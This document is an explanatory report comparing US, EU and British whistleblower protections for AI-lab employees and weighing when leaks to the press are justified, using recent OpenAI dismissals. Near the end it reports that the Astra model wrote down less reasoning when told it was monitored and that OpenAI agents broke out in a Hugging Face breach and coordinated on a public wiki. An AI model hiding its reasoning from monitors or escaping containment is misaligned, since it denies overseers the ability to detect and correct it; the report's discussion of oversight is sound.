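A worker who wins under Grassley's bill would get their job back with the same seniority, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs and expert witness fees. The bill does not mention shares, but it allows "any other appropriate remedy", so a court could order the company to restore lost shares. The ban on retaliation also extends to former workers and the terms that apply after they leave, so it should cover a threat like OpenAI's to cancel a former employee's vested equity for speaking to the government.

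A worker must first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Labor Department has not made a final decision within 180 days, and the worker has not delayed it in bad faith, the worker can take the case to federal court and have a jury trial. The worker must sue within six years of the retaliation, or within three years of when they learned or should have learned the relevant facts, whichever comes first, and cannot sue after ten years under any circumstances.

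A dismissed worker should file a complaint with the Labor Department within 90 days, because the bill borrows its procedure for these complaints from an aviation whistleblower law with that deadline. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) emphasises the six-year period, but a worker who missed the 90-day deadline might never reach the stage at which the longer one applies. Congress could avoid this problem by writing a deadline for the first complaint into the bill.

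The bill also takes its burdens of proof from the aviation law, and they are much the same as California's. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a worker suing under Sarbanes-Oxley, which uses the same burdens, need not prove that the employer meant to retaliate. That would help someone like Korbak, who has no document showing why OpenAI really fired him. But the bill expressly applies these burdens only to complaints before the Labor Department, so a judge would have to decide whether they also apply in court cases.

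Under the bill, employers could not use a contract, company policy or condition of employment to take away any of these rights. They also could not require workers to take these disputes to arbitration, in which a private decision-maker hears the case instead of a court. Arbitration is usually confidential, so other employees may never learn that a lab has faced a similar complaint before. A confidentiality agreement could no longer stop an employee from giving a document to Congress as part of a protected report, but it could still forbid them to give that document to a reporter. The bill also would not void non-disparagement clauses that prohibit public criticism.

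### Grassley's attempts to pass the bill

Grassley introduced the bill with two other Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and three Democrats, Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. A companion bill appeared in the House the same day, and AIP's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025*, a page tracking the legislation, lists one Republican and six Democratic co-sponsors.

Grassley chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, but his bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP). According to the Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote to the HELP chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support of the bill. The groups argued that insiders had often disclosed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal".

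In June 2026 Grassley and Coons tried to attach nearly identical protections to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Congressional Record (2026) lists their proposal as amendment 6115 to the bill for the 2027 fiscal year, filed on 24 June among more than 200 others. The Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", which meant senators had not approved it but could call it up later.

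According to Legal 500, Grassley asked the Senate in late September, just before Congress went into recess, to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a faster procedure without a normal vote. Any one senator can block such a request (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*). The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on 5 November. Legal 500 does not name an objector or give a reason for the failure.

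Senator Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, blocked a different AI bill the same month, but that is not evidence that he was the one who objected to Grassley's. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that on 16 September Paul blocked John Kennedy's proposal for an emergency "kill switch" in advanced AI systems. Paul objected that the requirement could affect products throughout the economy and that Congress should study the technology first. Someone could make a similar objection to the breadth of Grassley's bill, but a requirement to build a switch is quite different from a ban on punishing staff.

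Congress had not finished the defence bill by 1 December, so the whistleblower amendment had not become law through it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan push, supported by both parties' leaders in the House, to add restrictions on AI chip exports. Whistleblower protection would have to compete with such proposals for a place in the final text. If Congress leaves it out and does not pass Grassley's bill separately, the bill will lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 and will have to be reintroduced.

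### The Great American AI Act and the bill that followed

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a much larger proposal in June 2026. Their draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), contains new safety duties for developers and a section headed "Anti-retaliation protection for AI whistleblowers". Sayidali and colleagues still consider Grassley's bill the strongest federal proposal. They credit all the proposals with using reasonable belief as the standard, protecting both internal and external reports, and barring agreements that force future disputes into arbitration, though they credit the House draft with this "to an extent".

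The House draft could also help employees by giving them more federal violations to report. It would require audits of whether developers of the most advanced models follow its transparency rules and manage catastrophic risks adequately. If Congress passed these duties together with Grassley's bill, a researcher could report a breach as an "AI violation" without proving a substantial and specific danger. That would partly solve the problem of the skipped test, provided the federal rules required the test.

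But the House draft might take away some state protection. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that it would override state laws on how companies build AI models for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the provision. Trahan's office said it would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If SB 53's whistleblower section went with the rest of that law, California researchers could lose its anonymous reporting channel and its ban on contracts that prevent protected reports. General whistleblower laws, such as section 1102.5 in California and section 740 in New York, would probably survive because they do not regulate how companies build models. Employees could instead rely on them when reporting breaches of the new federal duties.

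Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into separate bills. Its safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which they and four colleagues introduced on 23 July, according to the Office of Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Saxena lists its main duties as publishing information about models, planning for severe risks, reporting safety incidents and submitting to outside review. Whistleblower protection is not on that list, so the new bill may not have kept the draft's whistleblower terms. Congress could still pass Grassley's bill separately.

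By December, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. Her version would override only state AI laws that are less strict than the federal one. This would be safer for California employees, but the courts might have to decide which law is stricter when one protects more people and the other covers more kinds of danger.

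Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 seats in the new Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so a new whistleblower law would still need some Republican support. Grassley's bill has had Republican sponsors from the start, but Trahan's bill may soon lose its Republican sponsorship.

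## European and British law: when telling the press is protected

An employee of a private company in the European Union or Britain can be legally protected against dismissal for giving confidential information to a journalist. Usually the employee must first have tried an official route or have had a good reason to skip it. The European Court of Human Rights, which is not part of the EU, applies a looser test that depends on the facts of each case. In 2023 it ruled for a man who had gone straight to a journalist about practices that were legal.

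### Three ways to qualify under Article 15

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive, covers people who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors, trainees, shareholders, job applicants and former staff. The directive sets minimum terms that each member country writes into its own law, so a dismissed worker sues under national law, such as French or Irish law.

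The information must concern a breach of EU law in an area the Directive covers, such as product safety, public health or data protection. A breach that is very likely to happen also counts, as does conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules. The Directive does not cover a danger that involves no such breach or conduct, however serious it is. The worker must also have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true.

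Under Article 15, a worker who meets these terms can go public in any of three situations:

1. The worker has reported the breach to the authorities, either directly or after telling the company, and no appropriate action has followed in time. An authority has three months to respond, or six in justified cases.
2. The worker has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
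3. The worker has reasonable grounds to believe that a report to the authorities would bring a risk of retaliation or have little prospect of success. Someone might destroy the evidence, for instance, or the authority might be colluding with the company.

Koivula and Koch, of the Future of Life Institute and AIWI, write in a guide to the Directive that an unanswered internal report can be enough for the first situation. The Directive's wording is stricter and also requires a report to the authorities. The third situation does not cover someone who fears only that their manager will react badly to an internal complaint, because that person can go to an authority instead.

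What counts as "appropriate action" is also unclear. Under the Directive's definitions, an authority that looks into a report and closes the file has followed it up. A worker who thinks the authority was wrong would have to persuade a court that its response was inadequate.

Suppose the researcher who discovers that her lab skipped a biological-weapons test works in Paris. If the law required the test, she can report the breach to an authority, then go to a newspaper if no appropriate action follows within the time limit. She can go to the newspaper at once only if she has grounds to think the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger, and the missing test alone might not be enough.

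### Trade secrets and confidentiality agreements

A worker who follows the Directive's rules does not violate a confidentiality agreement if they had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach of the law. The Directive protects disclosures of trade secrets on the same condition. Unlike the American trade-secret immunity, this protection covers disclosures to a newspaper. An employer cannot use a contract to remove the protection or to require arbitration of future disputes.

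The necessity condition limits how much the worker can hand over. The Paris researcher could probably give a reporter the log that records the skipped test. If she added a description of the model's architecture that readers did not need to understand the breach, the lab could still pursue her for that part. She would also remain liable if obtaining the log was a crime in itself, such as hacking into a colleague's account. The Directive leaves the rules on classified information and legal privilege unchanged.

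The Directive makes retaliation easier for workers to prove than California law does. Once a worker shows that they made a disclosure and then suffered harm, the court presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had justified grounds. In California, the worker must first show that the report contributed to the dismissal. Retaliation under the Directive also includes blacklisting and "psychiatric or medical referrals". Blake Lemoine says Google suggested he take mental health leave, which resembles such a referral.

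### The AI Act and the AI Office's channel

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and the general-purpose models that many of them run on. Its Article 87, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. Article 87 took effect on 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date.

The European Union amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponing its main rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028. The amendments did not change Article 87 or the Act's general start date. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, says that any date the amendments did not address stays the same. The amended text in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* still gives 2 August 2026 as the general start date.

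The delay still has an indirect effect, because a company cannot breach a duty that does not yet apply to it. This matters less to staff at AI labs, since the duties on providers of general-purpose models began in August 2025. Providers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, so skipping a test could be an infringement. Koivula and Koch say it is uncertain whether the protection covers risks from a model that a company uses only internally, as labs often do with their newest models.

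The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these providers, opened a reporting channel in November 2025. According to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), the channel was the world's first to specialise in AI. AIWI had advised on its policies. The office accepts information about internal practices that may violate the AI Act, and about other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust. Protection against retaliation is narrower, because the person reporting must have reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of EU law.

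Anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of AI systems that the EU's AI Office supervises, can use the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. They can write in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without giving their name. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office confirms receipt within seven working days and decides within fourteen whether it can handle the case. It then has three months, or six in exceptional cases, to report on what it has done.

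When the channel opened, the Commission warned that people who breached a non-disclosure agreement by reporting a violation of the AI Act had no legal protection against retaliation, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*. They have had that protection since August 2026, though Koivula and Koch expected some countries to adapt their laws late.

A report to the AI Office has the same protection as one to a national authority. It is less clear whether a worker would be protected in going to the press if the office did not respond, because the first situation in Article 15 refers to the Directive's chapters on company channels and national authorities. A worker who may later want to speak publicly would be safer reporting to both the office and a national authority.

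### From Guja to Heinisch

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against the 46 countries of the Council of Europe, including Britain and every EU member. It applies Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. A dismissed worker can complain to the Court that the national courts failed to protect them, but cannot sue a company there.

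Iacob Guja was head of the press department at Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office. He gave a newspaper two letters that suggested politicians were interfering in a criminal case, and the office dismissed him. In *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), the court ruled that the dismissal violated his freedom of expression. Yurttaguel (2024) describes the six criteria it set out as a way to balance the public's interest in the information against an employee's duty of loyalty:

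- whether the employee had another effective way to report the problem;
- how strong the public interest in the information was;
- whether the information was authentic;
- how much damage the disclosure did to the employer;
- whether the employee acted in good faith, and not from a grievance or for personal gain;
- how severe the punishment was.

*Heinisch v. Germany* (2011) applied the criteria to a private-law employment contract, although the employer was state-owned. Brigitte Heinisch, a nurse at a Berlin care home, repeatedly told managers that staff shortages were putting elderly residents at risk, then filed a criminal complaint against the company. The German courts accepted the complaint as grounds for dismissing her, and the European court ruled that they had violated her rights. The European court counted it in her favour that she had not gone immediately to the media.

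### Halet's tax returns

Raphaël Halet worked in Luxembourg for the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), which arranged favourable tax treatment for multinational companies. In 2012, after a television programme had used another employee's documents to expose the practice, he gave the programme's journalist 14 tax returns and two covering letters. PwC identified and dismissed him, and a Luxembourg court convicted him of offences including theft and breach of professional secrecy. An appeal court reduced his sentence to a fine of €1,000.

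In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found, by twelve votes to five, that Halet's conviction for leaking documents from his employer, PwC, violated his freedom of expression. The court accepted that the documents were authentic and that he had acted in good faith. It reasoned that PwC's tax work was legal and was the firm's normal business, so there was no wrongdoing he could have asked his managers to stop. In such a situation, the court held, an employee may go directly to an outsider, including the media if necessary.

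The Luxembourg appeal court had held that the tax returns revealed nothing essential, new and previously unknown, and that the damage to PwC therefore outweighed the public interest. The European court replied that a public debate can continue for years, and that someone may have to raise an alarm several times before anyone acts. It added that ordinary taxpayers could understand a tax return more easily than the complicated agreements already published.

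The judges then weighed all the harm from the disclosure, including harm to PwC's clients and to the public interest in preventing theft and keeping professional secrets. PwC's reputation had suffered, but the judges saw no proof of lasting damage. They concluded that the public interest in the disclosure outweighed the harm, and that punishing Halet could discourage others from speaking.

The judgment is important for AI because a disclosure can be protected even if it reveals no breach of law. The court ranks information by the strength of the public interest, with unlawful conduct first, then legal but reprehensible conduct, then matters that cause serious public debate about whether there is any harm. Releasing a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor might belong in the second or third group. A researcher who revealed this could argue, as Halet did, that complaining internally about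 a deliberate and lawful business decision was pointless. The lab could answer that it employs safety researchers partly to challenge such decisions. The researcher would have a better case if the disclosure described the risk without revealing the technique.

However, the court was judging Halet's criminal conviction. It took his dismissal into account as part of his overall punishment but did not rule that PwC should have kept him. *Guja* and *Heinisch* are therefore better precedents for an employee who wants to challenge a dismissal.

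### Britain's tests for wider disclosure

Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who disclose signs of a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a likely danger to someone's health or safety, among other things, if they reasonably believe that doing so is in the public interest. The danger does not have to involve a breach of the law, so the Act covers warnings that the Directive leaves out. The Act also covers breaches of other countries' laws. A Google DeepMind researcher in London could therefore disclose a breach of the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53.

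It is easiest to qualify by telling the employer or the appropriate regulator on an official list. Section 43G sets stricter conditions for telling anyone else, including a journalist. The worker must meet all four:

- They reasonably believe that the information, and any allegation in it, is substantially true.
- They are not acting for personal gain, so a source who sells the story has no protection.
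- They have already told the employer or a listed regulator substantially the same thing, or they reasonably believe that the employer would punish them for doing so. If no listed regulator covers the problem, it is also enough to believe that the employer would probably conceal or destroy the evidence.
- Going to this recipient is reasonable in all the circumstances.

To decide whether the last condition is met, a tribunal considers who received the information, how serious the problem is, whether it is continuing, and how the employer or regulator responded to any earlier report. It also considers whether the disclosure broke a duty of confidentiality that the employer owed to someone else, such as a customer. The Act sets no waiting period, and an earlier report to the employer alone can be enough. In those respects it is easier to satisfy than Article 15, but a worker who meets every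 other condition can still lose if the tribunal thinks a newspaper was the wrong choice.

Section 43H removes the need for an earlier report if the problem is "exceptionally serious", a term the Act does not define. The worker must still believe that the information is substantially true, must not seek personal gain and must choose a reasonable recipient. Evidence that a model on sale could help someone make a biological weapon would have a good chance of qualifying, but a record of one skipped test might not.

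A confidentiality or non-disparagement clause has no effect in Britain if it would prevent a protected disclosure. The lifelong non-disparagement clause reported in DeepMind's British contracts therefore could not stop a researcher from making one, though it might still stop other criticism of the company. A researcher's dismissal is automatically unfair only if the disclosure was the only or main reason for it, which is harder to prove than what California requires.

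A reform that took effect in April 2026 added sexual harassment to the Act's list of subjects. It came from the Employment Rights Act 2025, which also contains measures against agreements that silence workers about harassment and discrimination. The reform did not change the conditions in sections 43G and 43H, so it does little for someone who wants to warn the press about an AI model.

### Which staff of American labs can use these laws

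A company's American ownership does not exempt its European offices. Koivula and Koch say that the Directive covers people based in the EU even if their contract is under foreign law, and people based elsewhere if their contract is under EU law. Citizenship is irrelevant. An OpenAI employee in Dublin can therefore rely on Ireland's version of Article 15, and a DeepMind researcher in London can rely on the British Act. Google's researchers in Zurich can rely on neither, because Switzerland is outside the EU, but Swiss courts must respect the Convention.

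A researcher in San Francisco can report to the AI Office but, as AIWI points out, gets no European protection against retaliation. If she and a colleague in Paris gave a newspaper the same evidence of a breach, the lab could probably dismiss her lawfully but not him. She might ask him to disclose it instead, but the Directive protects people who acquired the information through their own work, and the lab could still punish her for sending him documents he was not allowed to see.

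The Directive covers breaches at another organisation that a person deals with through work, so it may also protect an outside evaluator's own staff, whom SB 53 leaves out. But it does not clearly protect a lab employee who talks privately to an evaluator. Such a conversation is not a report to an authority or a public disclosure, and it counts as an internal report only if the lab has appointed the evaluator to receive such reports. An employee in Paris could therefore have clearer protection when speaking to a newspaper than when speaking privately to an evaluator such as METR.

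### Uncertainty for workers and mistakes for companies

Experts disagree about how much *Halet* helps whistleblowers. Voorhoof (2023), in *European Court of Human Rights (Grand Chamber): Halet v. Luxembourg*, calls the judgment "highly protective", while Verfassungsblog's *New Wine in Old Bottles* (2023) argues that it still falls short. Halet won more than ten years after giving the journalist his documents. He had lost in the Luxembourg courts and at the European court's first hearing, although each court applied the same six criteria.

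Four of the five dissenting judges thought the new category of information that causes public debate was vague enough to cover almost anything, even a leader's health. They wrote that it left both whistleblowers and prosecutors "facing difficult choices with uncertain outcomes". Article 15 is more predictable, since a worker at least knows how many months have passed since reporting to an authority. But Koivula and Koch warn that countries have implemented the public-disclosure rules differently, and the Commission reported in 2024 that several needed to improve protection against retaliation.

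Because of this uncertainty, workers have good reason to take legal advice before speaking to the press. It is a weak reason to prefer the American approach, though, since the rule in the Boeing auditors' case was clearer only because it protected no one who spoke to the press.

Companies, by contrast, object that an employee can be wrong and still be protected. A lab can lose customers over a false story, and a later correction may not bring them back. The Directive provides for penalties and compensation only when someone knowingly disclosed false information, so the company bears the losses from an honest mistake.

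The European court reduces this risk by requiring people to check what they can. In *Gawlik v. Liechtenstein* (2021), a hospital doctor had told prosecutors that he suspected a colleague of euthanasia. He had looked only at the electronic records, and the paper files would have shown that he was wrong. The court ruled that his dismissal did not violate his freedom of expression. An AI researcher may find it harder to check, because labs restrict access to sensitive projects and opening a file without permission can itself be a reason for dismissal. But the court expects only the checks that the circumstances allow.

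Mistakes are least likely when the employee has reported the problem and waited, because the authority has had time to investigate and the company may have had a chance to explain. They are more likely when an employee goes straight to the press over an imminent danger. A lab can reduce the risk of mistakes by answering internal warnings quickly and with evidence. An employee who has seen a convincing answer will find it harder to show reasonable grounds for going public.

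## Where legitimate safety disclosure ends: the cases compared

Of the people Google, OpenAI and Meta dismissed over alleged leaks between 2022 and 2026, only Blake Lemoine has acknowledged giving internal material to a journalist. No public evidence shows that any of the others did. A better recent test of when a warning to the press is justified came in September 2026, when one or more unidentified sources told The Information about a new technique in OpenAI's Astra model.

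### The dismissals side by side

| Employee | Recipient | Content | Earlier internal warning | Company's stated reason | Evidence made public | Does the employee admit the disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake Lemoine, Google, 2022 | A senator's office, then The Washington Post and the public | Documents alleging religious discrimination; conversations with LaMDA | Yes, to executives | Breaches of employment and data security policies | The LaMDA interview | Yes |
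| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2024 | Three outside researchers | A planning document on safety and security | Yes, a security memo to managers and the board | Leaking, by his account | None beyond his description | Yes, but he denies it was sensitive |
| Pavel Izmailov, OpenAI, 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | None known | Leaking, according to a press source | None | He has not said |
| About 20 people, Meta, 2025 | Unknown outsiders | Unknown | None known | Sharing confidential information outside the company | None | None has spoken publicly |
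| Tomek Korbak, OpenAI, 2026 | METR and its contractor, Ryan Greenblatt | Discussions of the Hugging Face investigation | Yes, about monitoring and METR's access | Mishandling sensitive information | None beyond his account | He admits the contact but denies a leak |
| Mikita Balesni, OpenAI, 2026 | Greenblatt | A proposal to keep models' reasoning visible | Yes, to a board member and an executive | Mishandling sensitive information | None beyond his account | He admits sharing an edited proposal but denies a leak |
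| Jasmine Wang, OpenAI, 2026 | None identified | An executive's email | Yes, about new model designs | Mishandling sensitive information | None beyond her account | She admits opening one email by mistake but denies sharing it |

All three companies objected to how employees had handled information, and none has publicly described any resulting damage. Five of the six named employees say they raised concerns internally before losing their jobs. According to The Indian Express, Wang wrote that OpenAI had pushed out others before her "under suspicious circumstances".

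The pattern suggests retaliation, but it could arise without any. Raising concerns was part of the job for most of these people. Someone who thinks they lost their job over a warning also has more reason to speak publicly than someone who leaked a product plan, so the known cases probably overrepresent safety disputes.

The employees differ most in how much permission they had. Lemoine went outside the company after Google's managers had rejected his claim. Aschenbrenner relied on what he says was common practice. OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR, and Balesni says the company authorised his conversation with Greenblatt. The three researchers' letter described Balesni's role as "cross-company work" on preserving the ability to monitor AI, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. If that is accurate, talking to outsiders was part of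 his job too.

### Three tests for going public

The philosopher Richard De George proposed a rule of thumb for engineers and other workers in large corporations, which Lee (2006) reproduces in *DeGeorge's Conditions*. They may go public about a product's safety if:

- the product will do serious and considerable harm;
- they have told their superiors about it;
- they got no satisfaction and have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board.

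De George thinks employees who may go public have a duty to do so only if they also have documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and strong evidence that publicity will prevent the harm. Without such documents, they may speak but do not have to. His wording makes permission depend on whether the product really will do harm, so it does not settle whether an employee may speak out on a reasonable but mistaken belief. Whistleblower law usually protects an employee who does so.

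In *A Justification of Whistleblowing*, Kumar and Santoro argue that for whistleblowing to be even permissible, the whistleblower must have adequate evidence, give the audience useful information and pass on nothing they know to be false. The information must also serve the public interest, for example by revealing an injustice that its victims do not know about. To screen out selfish motives, they add a "harm test", under which the whistleblower should expect to risk more personally than they stand to gain. They reject disclosing outside a public organisation that has an established procedure for dealing with concerns, but not if the procedure is missing or prevents the problem from being put right.

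Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, sets three conditions for a justified leak. The secret must concern serious wrongdoing, or policies the public ought to know about and debate. The leaker should try lawful routes first, unless these would be useless. The leaker should also limit the damage by choosing recipients carefully and editing the material. Delmas treats these conditions as guides to judgement, not as a strict definition.

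Delmas, Kumar and Santoro were writing about state secrets, so their tests need some adjustment for companies. Delmas considers leaking from a democratic government wrong by default because it interferes with powers that citizens have collectively assigned. Nobody elected the managers of an AI lab, so leaking from a lab is not wrong for that reason. But citizens also have a weaker claim to know a company's plans than their own government's. Their claim is strongest when the company's decisions expose them to a danger they have not accepted.

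### Lemoine and Aschenbrenner

Lemoine does badly on De George's test, which concerns harm done by a product. He feared harm to the chatbot, and he is not known to have approached Google's board. His evidence was also too weak to meet Kumar and Santoro's standard. Their idea of the public interest covers injustice to members of a political community, but it doesn't settle the question he was raising, whether something like LaMDA could have interests that count.

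Lemoine's disclosure is easier to justify under Delmas's test. The public had good reason to debate a chatbot that could convince an experienced engineer it was conscious, even if he was wrong. He had already gone to executives and, by his account, a senator's office, and the interview gave rivals little they could use. But this justification rests on what LaMDA could do to people, while his main argument in 2022 was about its feelings. None of the tests settles whether a disclosure can be justified by a better reason than the one the person gave at the time.

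The tests fit Aschenbrenner's planning document poorly because he did not publish it. He wanted comments from three researchers, so he had no complaint to raise internally first. Delmas's advice about editing and choosing recipients counts in his favour, since he removed a reference to a computing cluster. But whether he was entitled to decide what was safe to share depends on what OpenAI allowed in practice, which cannot be determined from ethical criteria.

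Aschenbrenner's security memo is easier to judge. De George treats the board as the last internal step before an employee may go public, so Aschenbrenner acted as a careful employee should when he took the memo to directors. A company that punishes employees for taking that step weakens its own argument that they should use internal channels.

### The source of the Astra report

The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that Astra and similar models would reveal less of their reasoning, and OpenAI soon confirmed this. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar cómo* (2026), the safety document OpenAI released with Astra reported that the model's chain of thought had become substantially harder to monitor. In one evaluation, telling Astra that someone was monitoring its reasoning led it to write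 down less of that reasoning.

This was a serious subject. Greenblatt wrote that the Hugging Face investigation would have been much harder without records of the agents' reasoning. Constantin (2026) noted in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report this kind of change. Still, a less visible chain of thought hurts nobody directly, and De George does not explain whether "serious harm" includes making other harms harder to detect.

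Nobody outside knows whether the Astra source first complained internally. Balesni and others had raised the issue, and Delmas would let a whistleblower rely on colleagues' experience of complaining. She defends Edward Snowden, who exposed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA), partly because four NSA employees had used official routes and suffered retaliation. That argument helps the Astra source only a little, because by 1 September OpenAI had not fired Balesni, and there is no public sign that it had refused his proposal. De George's test would require the source to have personally complained internally first.

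The benefit is also uncertain. OpenAI released Astra and admitted the problem two days after the article, so the article may have told readers little that they wouldn't soon have learned anyway. Or OpenAI may have been more candid because the story was already out. A draft of the safety document from before 1 September would help show which is true. What the source knew also matters, because someone who expected OpenAI to stay silent had a much better reason to speak.

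The harm test would probably count in the source's favour, since the leak put their job at risk, unless they stood to gain from helping a rival. But the test measures only the danger to the whistleblower, not the danger to everyone else. Oddly, harsher punishment for leaks also makes the test easier to pass, while laws that protect or reward whistleblowers make it harder. Kumar and Santoro accept that the test is not enough by itself.

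Delmas's condition about limiting harm separates two parts of the disclosure. Readers needed to know that Astra was harder to monitor. They had much less need to know the technique, which Mint's *Caution* calls "recurrent depth". A rival could use that name as a clue. It is unclear whether the source supplied the name or journalists found it elsewhere. A source who expected OpenAI to hide the effect on monitoring had a good case for revealing it, but a poor one for identifying the method.

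### The argument for strict confidentiality

People do try to steal AI labs' secrets. A hacker broke into OpenAI's messaging system in 2023 and stole design details, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that police arrested a Saudi national in 2026 for allegedly bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI, weeks before the company fired the three researchers. Publishing a design can spread it more widely than theft does, because every competitor and hostile government gets it at once.

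A warning can spread the danger it describes. If a lab has found that a less transparent design produces a better model, rivals who learn how it works have a reason to copy it. LawAI warns that a law protecting public disclosure of a model's dangerous capabilities could make it easier for criminals or foreign powers to reproduce those capabilities.

Defenders of the press can answer that these are reasons to withhold designs, not to hide the fact that managers ignored a failed test. That answer covers most cases but not quite all, because competitors learned that Astra's approach could work merely from the news that it had become more capable while showing less of its reasoning. But OpenAI published much the same information two days later, so it cannot have thought the news too dangerous to release.

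Leaks can also be mistaken or one-sided. Kumar and Santoro discuss the objections of Rahul Sagar, a political theorist who argues that leakers have only some of the relevant information and cannot foresee the effects of their disclosures. Leakers also act on private judgement, and if they stay anonymous, nobody can examine their motives. A lab researcher might, for example, publish an alarming test result without knowing that another team has already fixed the problem.

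Kumar and Santoro reply that nobody has complete information, so Sagar's standard would rule out every disclosure. They would require good evidence instead, and they prefer an anonymous disclosure to silence when the evidence is sound and speaking openly is too risky. Their standard works well for a document that a journalist can authenticate, but less well for a test result, because the company may hold the only data that could show whether the result still applies. A company that thinks a leak is misleading can release more of the record, but sometimes only by revealing another secret.

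Confidentiality also supports frank discussion. OpenAI's research leaders said in a statement that they could not do their work "without a high degree of trust" (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). Joshua Achiam had made a similar point when he objected to the Right to Warn letter.

The public benefits when this trust leads a lab to admit evaluators. METR learned the scale of the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI gave it access. According to the Wall Street Journal's report in Hindustan Times, METR's findings prepared the way for the first national panic over AI safety. They alarmed Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who resigned days later with a widely read warning about human extinction. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed pacing the most advanced research. An inquiry that OpenAI had permitted thus changed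 the public debate. If the evaluators' contacts had leaked designs during that inquiry, OpenAI would have had a reason to refuse the next one.

This is a better argument than one based on profits, because it appeals to the public's interest in safety. But a lab can destroy that trust too, by restricting what evaluators see or by dismissing staff without explaining why.

### The argument for the press

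Officials who receive a warning may have no power to act on it, especially if the company has broken no law. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that AI is moving too fast for the public to wait for legislation. He thinks publicity works partly because companies fear that their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys" and leave. A newspaper story can therefore put pressure on a lab even when regulators have no power to act.

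His main example is a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been quietly circulating. Under the draft, the government could halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a detailed case and took it to one federal court in Washington. An order to halt training would lapse after 45 days. The bill would also have stopped states from requiring companies to publish safety plans or report incidents. If labs can help decide how much power officials have, it is risky to make those officials the only outsiders allowed to hear a warning.

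A defender of confidentiality could accept all this, because a draft bill contains no model designs. They could also say that Congress should give regulators more power instead of leaving safety to newspapers. That would be better in the long term, but it would not help an employee who discovers a danger before Congress acts.

Internal reports may also go to the people who accepted the risk, as reportedly happened with the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face breach. In late October 2026, OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Monitors built after an incident may be unusually good at spotting that incident, but the result still suggests that the two employees had identified a problem OpenAI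 could have acted on.

Some organisations have corrected problems only after the press reported them. OpenAI dropped the threat to departing employees' equity from its exit papers after Vox reported it, and the US government restored air marshals to overnight flights after the press reported Robert MacLean's disclosure. Companies may also keep quiet about incidents that would help outsiders judge the danger. The Next Web criticised OpenAI for withholding a known breakout by its agents while a later one, the Hugging Face breach, was in the news. In the withheld incident, two months earlier in May, agents had coordinated their activity on a public German wiki. OpenAI has not said whether it used that incident when it investigated the Hugging Face breach.

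These examples do not show how often leaks help, because successful leaks attract more attention than useless ones. Companies also sometimes act on safety concerns without a leak. In the week the firings became public, OpenAI cancelled the launch of its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. But this followed a summer of hostile coverage, so it is weak evidence of how a lab behaves without public scrutiny.

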